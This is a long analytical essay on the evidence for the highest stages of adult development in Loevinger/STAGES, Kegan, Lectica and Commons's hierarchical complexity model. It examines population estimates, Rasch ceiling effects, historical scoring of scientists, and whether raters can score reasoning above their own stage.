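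Using a Rasch analysis, Murray found that the levels from 2.0 to 6.0 were spaced fairly evenly. The test distinguished well between O'Fallon's six "person perspectives", each of which covers two levels, but less well between the two levels within a perspective. Levels 6.0 and 6.5 both belong to the sixth perspective, so they are among the pairs the test separates least well, and they are also where it has the least data. For the main analysis Murray used only the 448 tests that O'Fallon had scored herself, to exclude differences between raters. The full set gave similar results, but the even spacing may partly reflect how consistently O'Fallon applies her own scoring rules.

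In *A Response to Critiques of the STAGES Developmental Model* (2017), O'Fallon, Murray and colleagues report that STAGES reproduces Cook-Greuter's scores up to level 4.5. Above that level they had less data and the two scoring methods differed, so they used other statistics and found strong agreement between raters. This agreement shows that trained raters can apply the rules for the top levels consistently, but not that a 6.0 answer is more complex than a 5.5 answer, since raters could agree just as well about a difference in style. Following people over time is a better test, because people should reach 5.5 before 6.0. Murray cites longitudinal data that support the order of the top levels, although few people have reached the last two.

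The evidence for Kegan's fifth order, the self-transforming mind, comes from interviews. According to Kegan's *In Over Our Heads* (1994), people rarely move beyond the fourth order, the self-authored mind, and never before their forties. Researchers use his interview far less than sentence completion because, as Murray notes, it takes much longer to give and score. Samples are therefore small and include few people, if any, at rare stages.

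Lectica has observed level 13 in "only a tiny fraction of the population" but does not give the number of people. Its example for this level is a possible achievement rather than a typical statement. Someone might coordinate a principle about the social contract with one about human capability to design an education system. Slow growth helps to explain why level 13 is so rare. According to Lectica, people gain on average 0 to 5 points a year from level 11 upwards, and growth slows as they rise. Even someone who started at 1150 and gained 5 points every year would need 30 years to reach 1300, where level 13 begins.

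### Estimates for the whole population

These counts do not show how common the upper stages are, because the people who take the tests are not typical. Murray points out that no estimate from sentence completion rests on a random sample. Loevinger's early estimates drew on studies of a few hundred people at most, and many of those studies covered particular groups, such as pregnant women or prisoners. From figures Cook-Greuter published in 2013, Murray estimates that about 2 per cent of the general population and 7 per cent of professionals are above level 4.5. In the STAGES database, 207 of the 740 tests, or 28 per cent, scored above that level. Most of the people in the database were professionals with degrees, and many were clients of O'Fallon's company.

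A poor estimate of how common each stage is can also affect an individual's score. Loevinger's rule for combining 36 completions into one overall stage uses Bayes' theorem, so the rarer a stage is, the more evidence a rater needs before assigning it. Suppose people at a stage are three times as likely as everyone else to write a certain kind of completion. If one person in ten is at that stage, a rater needs five such completions to be 95 per cent sure that the writer is too, and if one in a hundred is, the rater needs seven. Murray's statistical consultants objected that the rule wrongly treats the 36 completions as independent of one another. Cook-Greuter thought the rule unsuitable for the top stages and set stricter requirements there, which she called arbitrary in the sense of reasoned and deliberated.

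The best-known estimate for the MHC comes from Commons and Richards, who think that only 20 per cent of Americans can reason at the systematic order without support. Commons and Bresette call the figure a guess, based on people's professions rather than a survey of reasoning. They believe that about 20 per cent of people work in professions that demand systematic reasoning, and that these professions require graduate degrees. As support, they cite the share of residents with graduate or professional degrees in Plano, Texas (17.6 per cent), and Geneva, New York (19.5 per cent).

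Neither place is typical of the country. In the 2000 census, about 9 per cent of Americans aged 25 and over held a graduate degree. A degree is also a rough guide to stage. In the four-story problem, about a third of the graduate students scored below systematic, while some undergraduates scored systematic or higher. The true figure could be well below 20 per cent, or above it if many people without graduate degrees reason systematically.

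Commons and Bresette make a second estimate, from Dawson's data on moral reasoning, that each stage lies one standard deviation above the last. If reasoning follows a normal curve, the two estimates together imply a proportion for every higher order. The top 20 per cent of a normal curve starts 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the proportion of people who reach an order k steps above systematic is

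1 − Φ(0.84 + k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal population that falls below z standard deviations. This gives about 3.3 per cent at the metasystematic order or higher, 0.2 per cent at the paradigmatic and 0.006 per cent at the cross-paradigmatic. In a country with 200 million adults, about 12,000 would reason at the cross-paradigmatic order.

That is far more people than Commons and Bresette's examples of cross-paradigmatic thinkers would suggest, since the examples are a handful of scientists and philosophers from the past five centuries. Commons and Bresette could reply that major innovation also takes the right personality, education and culture, all of which they discuss. If so, a list of famous innovators would miss nearly everyone who can reason at this order. Alternatively, the spacing Dawson found in moral interviews may not continue so far up the scale. Nobody has the data to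 decide between these explanations.

### Scoring scientists from their achievements

Commons and Bresette rely on history because people who can perform cross-paradigmatic tasks are rare. They score each scientist by naming the paradigms he combined, as Commons and Richards did with Einstein. In their account, Newton combined his new calculus with a physics made up of separate laws; Darwin combined biology, geology, ecology and palaeontology; and Copernicus combined a sun-centred view of the planets with the geometry of ellipses.

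The account of Copernicus is wrong because he built the planets' motions out of circles. Johannes Kepler introduced ellipses more than sixty years later. A scorer could reasonably replace ellipses with the mathematical astronomy Copernicus inherited and keep him at the same order. But if the score stays the same when one of the two paradigms changes, the paradigms probably didn't determine it. Copernicus's place in the history of science seems to have had more influence.

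Darwin's score has a similar problem. In one passage Commons and Bresette reach it by listing the fields he combined, and in another they start from his finches. Darwin saw that various finches on the Galápagos Islands filled roles that many separate species of bird filled on the mainland. Commons and Bresette treat the island and mainland birds as two systems, so comparing them is metasystematic. They then raise the score to cross-paradigmatic because Darwin made sense of the birds without support. By their own count, however, discovering a phenomenon without support adds three orders, which would make the score meta-cross-paradigmatic instead.

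Commons and Bresette also bring fame into the scoring, because they count an act as "truly creative" only if it reaches enough people to survive in a culture. This makes sense in a study of how innovations change societies, but it is a poor measure of how complex the reasoning was. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. His influence then grew, although the reasoning in his paper was the same.

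Alfred Russel Wallace would make a better test. He arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, and the Linnean Society in London heard papers by both men at the same meeting in 1858. If an order belongs to a task and not to a person, Wallace's theory should score about as high as Darwin's of the same date. Who was first has no bearing on how complex each man's reasoning was, though Commons and Bresette insist that only one person at a time invents something, even if a second is only a millisecond behind.

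Commons and Bresette give reasons for each case, but their approach is closer to classification by fame than to measurement. To measure the complexity of historical work, raters would need to score texts without knowing who wrote them, with work by ordinary scientists of the same period mixed in. If the raters agreed with one another and still placed Darwin and Newton higher, their scores would be evidence for the upper orders. The current cases show only that someone who already knows a great achievement can describe it as a combination of paradigms.

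### The dispute over a separate systematic stage

Some psychologists doubt that even the lowest postformal stage is distinct from formal operations. If systematic reasoning is built out of formal reasoning, people should need full formal reasoning before they can reason systematically. The Finnish psychologist Eeva Kallio tested this in *Systematic Reasoning* (1995). She gave 35 university students from the humanities and social sciences two tests of formal reasoning, one about chemicals and one about plants, and two postformal tests, the four-story problem and a balance-beam task. She used each student's higher score from each pair of tests.

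The two sets of scores were correlated, but Kallio found that full formal operations were not necessary for systematic thinking. She used the higher of each participant's two formal scores, so a poor result on only the chemicals task or only the plants task cannot explain this finding. She concluded that researchers should define systematic reasoning more strictly, and suggested metasystematic reasoning as a possible postformal mode.

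*Formal operations and postformal reasoning*, which used only the chemicals and the four stories, had a similar result. None of the students who fell short of formal reasoning on the chemicals showed postformal reasoning on the stories. Among the rest, some students without full formal reasoning showed postformal reasoning, and those with full formal reasoning were no more likely to show it. This study also had 35 students from the humanities and social sciences, so the two papers may describe some of the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

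In *Formal, Systematic, and Metasystematic Operations with a Balance-Beam Task Series*, Commons (1995) replied to Kallio that differences in task, domain and scoring could produce such results. When people worked only on balance beams and extensions of them, those who performed at the higher stage could also perform at the lower stages. This answers part of the objection, because a student may understand rankings better than chemicals, and the MHC claims a fixed order of development only within one domain. But the result does not show that the stages are separate. People who can multiply three-digit numbers can usually multiply two-digit numbers too, which does not make three-digit multiplication a new stage of reasoning.

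A gap on a Rasch scale between the hardest formal tasks and the easiest systematic ones would be better evidence. *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders* (Commons, Li and colleagues, 2014) tested for such a gap with 113 adults recruited through online mailing lists. Participants saw which treatments had left a piece of laundry clean and predicted the outcome of new ones. The easiest problems only required them to repeat an outcome they had just seen. Harder problems increased in complexity one order at a time, up to the systematic order.

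The difficulties of adjacent orders did not overlap, and the orders were about equally far apart. The systematic problems involved more work, but that alone does not explain why they were harder. In an earlier study by Commons of the same kind of problem, a task's order predicted its difficulty very closely, and the number of calculations explained only about one per cent more of the variation. These results support a real step between the formal and systematic problems on this test. They are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the researchers chose which problems to write, and a gap can appear either because the mind develops in steps or because nobody wrote a problem of intermediate difficulty. The study also stopped at the systematic order, so it provides no evidence about the metasystematic order or anything above it.

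Commons, Ross and Miller, in *Why Postformal Stages of Development are not Formal, but Postformal*, argue that the distinction between formal and postformal stages follows from the model's axioms and needs no such gap. They give the equations x = ½y − 2z and 2x = y + 2z. Someone using formal reasoning can rearrange each separately to get y = 2x + 4z and y = 2x − 2z. Setting these equal shows that z must be 0. In their view, no formal action leads a person to combine the equations, because formal actions relate variables and this step relates relations. They compare this distinction to set theory, in which a set is never the same as one of its members.

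The argument shows that a pair of equations has a different structure from a single equation, but it cannot show that people need a new stage of development to go from one to the other. Many fourteen-year-olds learn to solve simultaneous equations at school. Finding out whether they are reasoning in a new way or following one more procedure requires evidence about people, which axioms cannot provide. Commons, Ross and Miller also mention that a team using the MHC's scoring manual had found postformal stages in data from another critic, Marchand, who continued to question them. The manual assumes the stages she doubted, so this result could hardly have persuaded her.

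The dispute is partly about where Piaget's last stage ends. Dawson's paper counts the systematic order as part of Piaget's formal operations, and Kohlberg once called the same level "consolidated formal operations". Commons and Bresette include Kallio's stages in a table comparing those of more than twenty theorists. Her sequence has "generalized formal" reasoning at the systematic order and "postformal" reasoning only at the metasystematic order. She and Commons may therefore agree that some people coordinate several relations at once, but disagree about whether to call this a new stage.

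Commons and Bresette present the table as a sign of growing consensus, although most of its sequences stop at the metasystematic order or below. Kallio (2015), however, describes the field as "very fragmented" in *From causal thinking to wisdom and spirituality*, and says researchers keep creating new models, which produces an ambiguous picture of adult thinking.

### Overlap with intelligence

A high stage score might also mostly reflect high intelligence. Cohn and Westenberg tested this for ego development in a 2004 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 5,648 participants. The average correlation between scores on Loevinger's test and intelligence was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the intelligence test. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about 4 to 12 per cent of their variation. Murray cites the meta-analysis as evidence that Loevinger's test adds information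 beyond IQ and social background.

The result makes it unlikely that Loevinger's test is just an intelligence test in another form, but it is weaker evidence about her highest stage. A correlation across a whole sample mostly reflects the stages where most people are, so the few people at the top could score unusually high on intelligence tests without changing it much.

The result also does not carry over to the MHC. In the comparison that Commons and Richards report, Loevinger's test was the only measure unrelated to the four-story problem. Balance-beam and laundry problems have correct answers and resemble the reasoning questions in an intelligence test much more than unfinished sentences do. Commons and colleagues present the MHC as an alternative to the IQ test. To find out how different the two are, researchers would need to give both to the same people, including enough who can solve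 metasystematic problems.

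## Ceiling effects in stage instruments

The few people who reach the top of a stage scale may still differ in how complex their reasoning is. Whether their scores differ too depends on the instrument, which can have two kinds of ceiling.

A task ceiling occurs when no question on a test requires reasoning above a certain order. The laundry problems, for example, stop at the systematic order, so someone who can reason metasystematically scores the same as someone who is only good at systematic problems. A category ceiling occurs when the scoring manual has no code for answers more complex than its top category. If a person gives such an answer, the rater either has to put it in the top category or mistakes it for a simpler answer.

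| Instrument | Order the task requires | Highest score available |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry problems | Up to systematic | Systematic |
| Four-story problem | Metasystematic | A fourth metasystematic level, which nobody reached |
| Kohlberg's moral interview | None in particular | Stage 5 |
| STAGES sentence completion | None in particular | Level 6.5 |
| Computerised Lectical scoring | Depends on what the writer was asked | 1400 |

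Moral dilemmas and unfinished sentences have no correct answer, so they allow complex reasoning but don't require any particular level of it. Murray gives the example of completing a sentence about raising a family with "is a joy", which a person at almost any stage could write. A simple answer is therefore weak evidence that the person couldn't have given a more complex one. The scoring manual limits scores more firmly than the prompts do.

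Dawson's think-aloud study, in her paper for the Jean Piaget Society, shows how a category ceiling works. She gave the MHC raters a scale from 0 for primary to 10 for metasystematic, with a transitional score between each order and the next. Raters who saw a systematic speaker beginning to compare systems could give a 9, but if they saw a metasystematic speaker beginning to build a new paradigm, they could only give a 10, the same score as for an ordinary metasystematic passage. Two raters who disagreed about how far beyond metasystematic the speaker had gone would both have given a 10. Close agreement at the top of a scale can therefore come from the ceiling.

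The same study illustrates how a manual's criteria could lower the score of a complex answer. One rater trained in Kohlberg's system decided that a passage about Heinz was not systematic because the speaker focused on character, whereas a systematic speaker would have focused on what was right. This rule may work well for the people Kohlberg interviewed, but it would count against a philosopher who compared several ethical theories and concluded that character mattered most. Lectica's *Measurement* attributes this kind of error to small samples, in which the concepts participants happened to use become too closely identified with a stage.

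Adding a category to a scale does not remove its ceiling unless some task can measure the new category. Ross and her colleagues proposed adding a meta-cross-paradigmatic order to the MHC, but they did not provide a task for it. Even a score above the top category can be an artefact of the scoring formula. Murray recommends a new way of combining the 36 scores on a STAGES test, which averages the six highest, multiplies by 1.2 and subtracts 1. He chose the formula to stay close to the older method on average. An average of 5.0 stays at 5.0, but someone with six completions at the top level, 6.5, would score 6.8, although no such level exists and no rater would have scored any of the completions above 6.5.

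Murray's data suggest a way to detect a category ceiling. From level 2.0 to level 6.0, the scores within a single test follow a roughly normal curve, with about the same spread whatever the person's overall level. Someone whose reasoning centred on 6.5 should therefore produce some completions above 6.5. With no code for these, they would be scored 6.5, and the spread would shrink. The data include four tests at that level, which is too few to look for the effect.

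### The arithmetic of a perfect score

The Rasch model calculates the chance of passing a task from the difference between ability and difficulty. Applying it to ten tasks, each with a difficulty of 2 logits, shows how much a task ceiling hides.

| Ability (logits) | Chance of passing each task | Chance of passing all ten | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
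| 8 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 6.4 |

The standard error is the usual margin of uncertainty in an estimate of ability. It depends on how unpredictable the results are:

SE = 1 / √(Σ P(1 − P))

where P is the chance of passing each task and the sum runs over all the tasks. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. A researcher learns little from watching someone pass a task that they were almost sure to pass.

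The performer at 6 is about three times as likely to get a perfect score as the performer at 4, so a perfect score is some evidence of higher ability. But it barely distinguishes between abilities from 6 upward. The performer at 8 is only 1.2 times as likely to get a perfect score as the performer at 6, and a performer above 8 can be at most about 3 per cent more likely to get one than the performer at 8.

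Researchers commonly estimate ability by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ability that makes the observed score most probable. On the ten tasks this is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual one. For someone who passes nine, P must be 0.9, which gives

θ = 2 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 4.2

For someone who passes all ten tasks, P would have to be 1. But P equals exp(θ − 2) divided by 1 + exp(θ − 2), so it approaches 1 as θ increases without ever reaching it. A higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable, so no finite ability estimate maximizes that probability. The same happens when the tasks differ in difficulty, because a perfect score exceeds the expected score at any finite ability.

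Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, leaves out people who pass every item while it estimates everyone else's ability (Winsteps, *Extreme scores*). It then calculates a finite estimate for them by lowering their score slightly, by default 0.3 of a point (Winsteps, *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment*). On the ten tasks, the resulting score of 9.7 corresponds to an ability of about 5.5 logits. Performers at 4, 6 and 20 logits would all receive this estimate if they passed everything.

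Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight ways to estimate a value for a perfect score and considers most of the differences between them hair-splitting. All eight assume that the test was relevant to the person who took it, so a perfect scorer is probably only a little beyond its range. Wright's rule of thumb is to place a perfect score 1.0 to 1.2 logits above the next score down and to demand a convincing justification for anything further. Even 5.5 is slightly generous by that rule, since it is 1.3 logits above the estimate for nine out of ten. The assumption is reasonable when a class of twelve-year-olds takes a test for twelve-year-olds, but it has no basis when the tester does not know the performer's range, which is when a ceiling matters most.

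Adding tasks of the same difficulty makes the estimate more precise, but researchers need many of them. To estimate an ability of 6 with a standard error of 1, a researcher needs 57 tasks of difficulty 2 or four tasks of difficulty 6. For an ability of 8, the number of tasks at difficulty 2 rises to about 400.

Even 400 tasks might not measure reasoning above the systematic order if all of them are at that order. Differences among very able people would then reflect how often they make mistakes, and someone who rarely makes mistakes may be careful without being able to compare whole systems. The Rasch model places carefulness and complexity on a single scale. Adding harder tasks does not necessarily solve this, because a longer multiplication is harder without being of a higher order. A test designer can therefore raise a test's ceiling in logits without raising the highest order it can measure.

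The MHC avoids infinite estimates because Commons and colleagues record only the highest order a person has completed. But one success at an order is enough to place a person at that stage. A performer at 0 logits has a 12 per cent chance of passing each of the ten tasks, and so a 72 per cent chance of passing at least one. This person would usually get the same stage as the performer at 8 logits. The top stage on a test can therefore include both people who barely reached it and people far beyond it.

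### Tests made for older people

Schools have long faced task ceilings with gifted children, who get nearly everything right on tests for their own age. The University of Iowa's Belin-Blank Center, in *Academic Talent Search*, calls this "hitting the ceiling". The remedy is above-level testing, giving a child a test made for older students. Stanley (1990), in *Leta Hollingworth's Contributions to Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, credits the psychologist Leta Hollingworth with pioneering it among children with extremely high IQs in New York. Universities have since built talent searches on the method, and *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) reports about fifty years of experience with them.

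Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, found that advocates of above-level testing frequently gave five reasons for it, including a higher ceiling, more variation between scores and better reliability. The Rasch model shows why these three go together. If the performers at 4 and 6 logits take ten new tasks of difficulty 5, they pass 2.7 and 7.3 on average, compared with 8.8 and 9.8 on the original tasks. The standard error of each ability estimate on the new tasks is about 0.7 logits.

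This works because the harder questions have already been calibrated. The test's makers wrote questions they could answer themselves, gave them to older students, and used the responses to measure how difficult each question was. Applying the results to a younger child also requires each question to work the same way at both ages. It would not if, for example, the older students recognised a method from class that the child had to invent. Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016) examined this problem in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*.

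Psychologists can use the same approach over most of a stage scale by giving adolescents problems calibrated on adults, or adults problems calibrated on specialists. Lectica's *MindLog™ Scores & Growth Charts* reports that people tend to score higher in fields where they are expert and that philosophers tend to score highest of all, so problems calibrated on philosophers could be used to test nearly everyone else. But philosophers have no higher-scoring group above them, so anyone testing them above their level would have to write tasks that nobody had solved and estimate the difficulty without any responses.

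### Extrapolating from equal spacing

A regular pattern in the difficulty of lower-order tasks might substitute for responses to higher-order ones. In the laundry study, Commons and colleagues found that the orders were equally spaced in difficulty, which they describe as apparent "empirical and mathematical confirmation" of equally spaced stages. If the spacing continued upwards, a researcher could predict the difficulty of a metasystematic or paradigmatic problem by adding the same distance for each higher order.

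The finding is less exact than it sounds. Commons and colleagues report that the orders would have had to deviate from a straight line by more than a quarter of an order for the deviation to be statistically significant. A smaller curve could have escaped them, and small curves grow when somebody extends them. Suppose a test covers six orders, numbered n = 0 to 5, and the true difficulties depart from a straight line between the lowest and the highest by

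0.04 × n × (n − 5)

orders. Within the test, the departure is never more than 0.24 of an order. If the curve continues, a straight-line prediction is off by 0.24 of an order one step above the test, 0.56 two steps above and 0.96 three steps above. For a test that ends at the systematic order, as the laundry problems did, the third step is the cross-paradigmatic order, and the prediction there would be wrong by nearly a whole order.

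There is no particular reason to expect this curve rather than another, or a straight line. The example shows that data that look linear up to the systematic order are compatible with a wide range of results three orders higher. Nobody has written cross-paradigmatic laundry problems that could narrow that range.

Even a correct prediction of a task's difficulty would not measure a person's ability. If a researcher knew that paradigmatic problems have a difficulty of 8 logits, that would do little to place a person who had passed ten problems of difficulty 4. Someone with an ability of 8 would have a 0.83 chance of passing all ten, but would pass only half of the paradigmatic problems. Someone with an ability of 12 would almost certainly pass all ten, and would pass nearly all of the paradigmatic problems. To distinguish between these abilities, the researcher would have to test the person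 on paradigmatic problems.

Lectica likens its scale to a thermometer, and the history of temperature shows how a scale can be extended beyond the range of its first instrument. An ordinary mercury thermometer is useless above about 357 °C, where mercury boils. Physicists measured hotter things with other instruments, such as gas thermometers and devices that compare the brightness of glowing objects, and checked them against one another at temperatures where more than one worked. They also had a theory that explained why the readings should agree. Stage researchers have several instruments that agree over the middle of the range, but none that is known to work where the others stop working.

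### The upper range of computerised Lectical scoring

Lectica puts the range of its scores at 650, for early speech, to 1400, although its scoring program needs no set tasks and so could in principle score text of any complexity. The highest score Lectica had recorded was 1375, for a philosophical text, and it estimates that the vast majority of adults perform between 1000 and 1130. Level 13 begins at 1300, so the range ends where a level 14 would begin, and Lectica has published no description of a level 14.

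The score of 1375 shows that the program can assign numbers near the top of its range, but it is harder to establish whether those numbers are accurate. Lectica reports high internal consistency, .95 or above since 2009, and considers its scores trustworthy to within a quarter or a fifth of a level. It also lists twelve groups of learners, of 16 to 185 people each, whom it tested before and after a course. Their averages ranged from 10.92 to 11.49. In a separate breakdown for one leadership programme, the seven upper-level managers averaged 11.6 at the end. These results support the program's precision around level 11, where these groups scored. They do not show that it can distinguish 1350 from 1375. To show that, Lectica would need many texts at that level and some independent reason to rank them.

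The program calculates its scores from a dictionary of words and phrases, each assigned to a quarter of a level. According to Lectica's *Computerized Lectical Assessment System*, people decide where every item belongs, and the algorithms are based on human analysis of more than 50,000 assessments. They aim to put each item at the lowest level where its simplest meaning is likely to be useful. In Lectica's example, "evidence" at first, in level 9, means something a person knows to be true. By early level 10, it means information from various sources that needs evaluating before it can support an argument.

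A writer with an idea more complex than anything in the dictionary can express it in old words or new ones. Darwin did both when he took "selection", which had a fairly simple meaning among animal breeders, and made the phrase "natural selection" from it. A dictionary that files words by their simplest useful meaning would place "selection" low, even where Darwin meant something more complex by it. It would have had no entry for "natural selection" until an analyst read him, understood the phrase and decided where it belonged. A few misplaced words would do little harm, because the program uses the distribution of items across a whole text. A text in which most of the important ideas were new would be a more serious problem.

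The pilot version, which used lists of words that first appeared at each level, had a ceiling because its highest category was level 12, single principles. According to Dempsey, the level 12 list had 5,107 items after the researchers added synonyms and antonyms from a thesaurus, compared with 13,754 for the level below. If any of the interviews contained level 13 reasoning, the human raters had already scored it as level 12, so its vocabulary went into that level's list.

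The current program compares the distribution of items in a text with a set of standard curves and picks the best fit, even if none fits well. Lectica gives each score a range based on the three best-fitting scores, and an unusually wide range means less certainty. But it attributes wide ranges to many causes, including short texts, memorised material, several authors, help from AI, and writing for a less educated audience. A text from beyond the top of the scale might also produce an odd range, or it might score close to 1400. Lectica could not tell from the range alone which of these had happened.

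Lectica continually revises the dictionary and adjusts old scores to match, usually by tiny amounts, so the dictionary's ceiling can change. Some of this work is now partly automatic because the analysts have found regularities in how vocabulary develops. For example, some new words do not usually appear next to certain conjunctions until the phase after they first occur. Lectica could apply such patterns to a level that nobody has written at, but that would be extrapolation, with the same risk as extending equal spacing.

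### Kohlberg's lowest stages

The bottom of Kohlberg's scale had a similar problem, which researchers were able to study. His youngest interviewees were ten, already too advanced to show him the simplest moral reasoning. His lower stages agreed poorly with the MHC's orders, and Dawson describes further evidence from his scoring manual. When she and her colleague Kay scored the manual's model answers with the MHC's rules, 23 per cent of the stage 1 answers came out as concrete instead of primary. Others came out as preoperational, an order below primary that has no clear counterpart in Kohlberg's sequence. Stage 1 therefore contained material from at least three orders.

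People who averaged stage 1 or 2 also had more scattered scores, covering a full stage on average, compared with 0.60 to 0.85 of a stage for people at stages 3 to 5. Dawson allows that young children may reason less consistently or that Kohlberg may have specified the lower stages badly. The model answers favour the second explanation, because the manual gives answers of different orders the same stage, which children's inconsistency cannot explain. According to work by Dawson that Dempsey quotes, Keller and colleagues also showed that stages 1 and 2 left out many moral concepts that young children express and underestimated their ability to take other people's perspectives.

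This is good evidence that a category at the edge of a sample can lump together reasoning of different orders, and that people in it can get scores that are too low. The top of a scale is also an edge, so stage 5, or STAGES level 6.5, may well contain several kinds of reasoning that a larger sample of complex answers would separate.

But the case does not show that the top stages are wrong. Kohlberg's stages 3 to 5 matched the MHC well, which is the best evidence available that his upper categories are sound. The match provides no evidence about reasoning beyond stage 5, because his manual has no higher stages to compare. The narrower spread of scores at his upper stages is also ambiguous. People near stage 5 can't score above it, so their scores would spread somewhat less even if their reasoning varied as much as anyone else's.

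Dawson and her colleagues could also examine reasoning below Kohlberg's stage 1. One of their comparisons used 378 moral interviews with people aged 5 to 86, and the MHC already had orders for reasoning that simple. Developmental psychologists had studied small children for decades, so such reasoning was known to exist and examples were easy to find. To do the same above the highest stage, researchers would need people who reason beyond it as reliably as five-year-olds reason below stage 1.

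## Whether raters can score reasoning above their own stage

If psychologists did find people who reason beyond the top of a scale, someone would still have to score their answers. A short argument suggests that nobody could:

- To score a response, a rater has to grasp how its parts fit together.
- People cannot grasp a structure more complex than their own stage.
- Nobody is above the highest human stage.
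- So nobody can score a response above the highest human stage.

"The highest human stage" can mean either the top category in a scoring manual or the most complex reasoning that any person achieves. Some people may well reason above the top category, since the manual's scores would not show it, but by definition nobody can reason above the human limit. The argument therefore applies only at that limit, wherever it is, and depends on the two claims about raters. Psychologists have evidence on both claims, though mostly from people and responses well below the top.

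### Preferring an argument and understanding it

The earliest evidence comes from ordinary people judging moral arguments. Nisan and Koriat (1989) suggest that people have an internal standard for comparing justifications, which may follow the order of Kohlberg's stages. In support, they cite a 1969 study by James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg of how people rated higher-stage arguments. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden explain in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (2001) that people in several experiments generally preferred arguments from above their own stage and rejected arguments from below it. But they could accurately restate arguments in their own words only up to one stage above their own.

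People sometimes preferred arguments they could not explain, perhaps because they liked the wording. Walker, de Vries and Bichard raised this possibility in 1984 and criticised the earlier studies for leaving out some of the stages. They had people compare pairs of statements from five stages, and found the same pattern after allowing for the difficulty of the language. However, when Rest asked 47 people to rank statements from six stages in 1973, he found no clear order. Boom and colleagues attributed this to the small sample.

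The paraphrasing results suggest that comprehension reaches about one stage higher than the argument assumes. Boom and colleagues find this puzzling, because in their view people reach the next stage by coming to understand the limits of their present one. One possible explanation is that people in an interview have to come up with an argument themselves, while people paraphrasing an argument have it in front of them, which is a form of support. Raters have the same support. If comprehension generally runs a stage ahead of what people produce, a rater at the highest human stage could score responses one stage above it, but no higher.

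Experiments like these also depend on the researchers' own comprehension, because they have to judge whether a participant's paraphrase is accurate. Walker and colleagues used criteria from Kohlberg's interview manual to do this. Researchers who did not understand the original argument could not tell a good paraphrase from a bad one, so they can find the limit of a participant's comprehension only if they understand more than the participant does.

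### Sorting nine statements

Boom and colleagues tested whether people could put arguments in order of sophistication. They started from Piaget's idea that people develop by reflecting on how they think. Someone at stage 3, for example, judges by what their immediate group expects. Once they realise that everyone else probably does the same, they see the limits of this view and begin to think about society as a whole, as people do at stage 4. If this is right, people should see what is wrong with arguments below their own stage, because they have outgrown them, but should struggle to order arguments above it.

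In the study, 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils each sorted three sets of nine statements from "simplistic" to "wise". The researchers adapted the statements from Kohlberg's scoring manual, with one statement in each set for every stage from 1 to 5 and every half-stage in between. One set gave reasons for Heinz not to steal the drug, another gave reasons for stealing it, and the third was about keeping a promise. All nine statements in a set supported the same choice, so participants could not sort them by whether they agreed with that choice. The researchers also kept the statements similar in length and checked that the language did not become significantly more complex at higher stages.

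| Group | Participants | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian pupils aged about 14 | 103 | 0.34 |
| Russian pupils aged about 16 | 93 | 0.42 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 0.53 |
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 0.59 |

Kohlberg's order described the data at least as well as any other. As Boom and colleagues had predicted, participants agreed more about the low-stage statements than about the high-stage ones. On average, the Dutch students separated the statements up to stage 4 but made no significant distinction between stages 4 and 5. The Russian pupils separated them up to about stage 3. Participants who scored higher on a separate questionnaire about moral reasoning kept the statements in order further up the scale.

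These averages make the limit look sharper than it was for individuals. Suppose someone sorts the lower statements perfectly and shuffles the top k at random. Their expected correlation with Kohlberg's order is

1 − k(k² − 1) / 720

If the Dutch students had shuffled only the top three statements, from stage 4 to stage 5, they would have averaged 0.97. If the youngest Russian pupils had shuffled only the top six, from the half-stage between 2 and 3 upwards, they would have averaged 0.71. The actual averages were much lower, so individuals must often have misplaced low-stage statements too. Only two of the 749 participants gave the same ranking in all three sets. Boom and colleagues attribute much of this variation to people interpreting the statements differently. The results look more like a gradual loss of reliability than a point where comprehension stops.

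The Dutch students may also have failed to separate stages 4 and 5 as a group because they disagreed about which was higher. If half of them firmly placed stage 5 above stage 4 and the other half firmly did the opposite, the average ranks would be the same as if everyone had guessed. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues have argued that the difference between these stages is really a political one between conservatives and liberals. Boom and colleagues could not completely rule this out. Repeating the task with new statements would help distinguish preference from guessing, because people with a political preference should keep to the same order and people who were guessing should not.

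The study probably had few participants who reasoned at stage 5, so it cannot show whether such people would have put the top statements in order. It is also only indirect evidence about raters, because the participants had not been trained to look for structure and the statements averaged between 54 and 74 characters. A trained rater has a manual, practice and usually much more text.

### What trained raters look at

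Dawson's think-aloud study suggests that even expert raters do not always work out the structure of a response before scoring it. In *Layers of Structure* she sorts the raters' reasons for their scores into three layers. The outer layer is content. For example, a rater might assign stage 3 because the speaker's main concern is care. The middle layer is what the content implies more generally, such as whether the speaker takes the viewpoint of one person or of society. The core is the form of the argument, which includes how abstract its concepts are and how the speaker connects them.

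Her eight raters used all three layers. All eight scored the passage about education and a "richer" life as formal, but for different reasons. Raters trained in Kohlberg's system considered what the speaker meant by an open mind and whether education was supposed to add to a life or transform it, while two of the MHC raters focused on the form of the argument. For a passage about Heinz, one rater asked whether the speaker's morality was conventional, another considered the speaker's social perspective, and two examined the logic. All the scores for that passage were formal except one, which was between formal and systematic.

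Raters can score some responses correctly without grasping their structure, by relying on features that usually go with a stage. Dawson noticed that some of the most experienced raters did this, having become a bit "lazy" about analysing structure. The shortcut works for familiar kinds of answers, but raters could not have learned which features go with a stage that none of them had ever scored, and the features of lower stages might mislead them. Scoring responses above the top of the scale may therefore require a grasp of structure, even if scoring most responses does not.

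Analysing structure directly also requires some understanding of content. The MHC rater who misread "richer" had to correct her reading before she could analyse the argument. If the speaker had used concepts the rater did not understand, the rater could not have told whether each summed up a system of ideas or was only a vague label.

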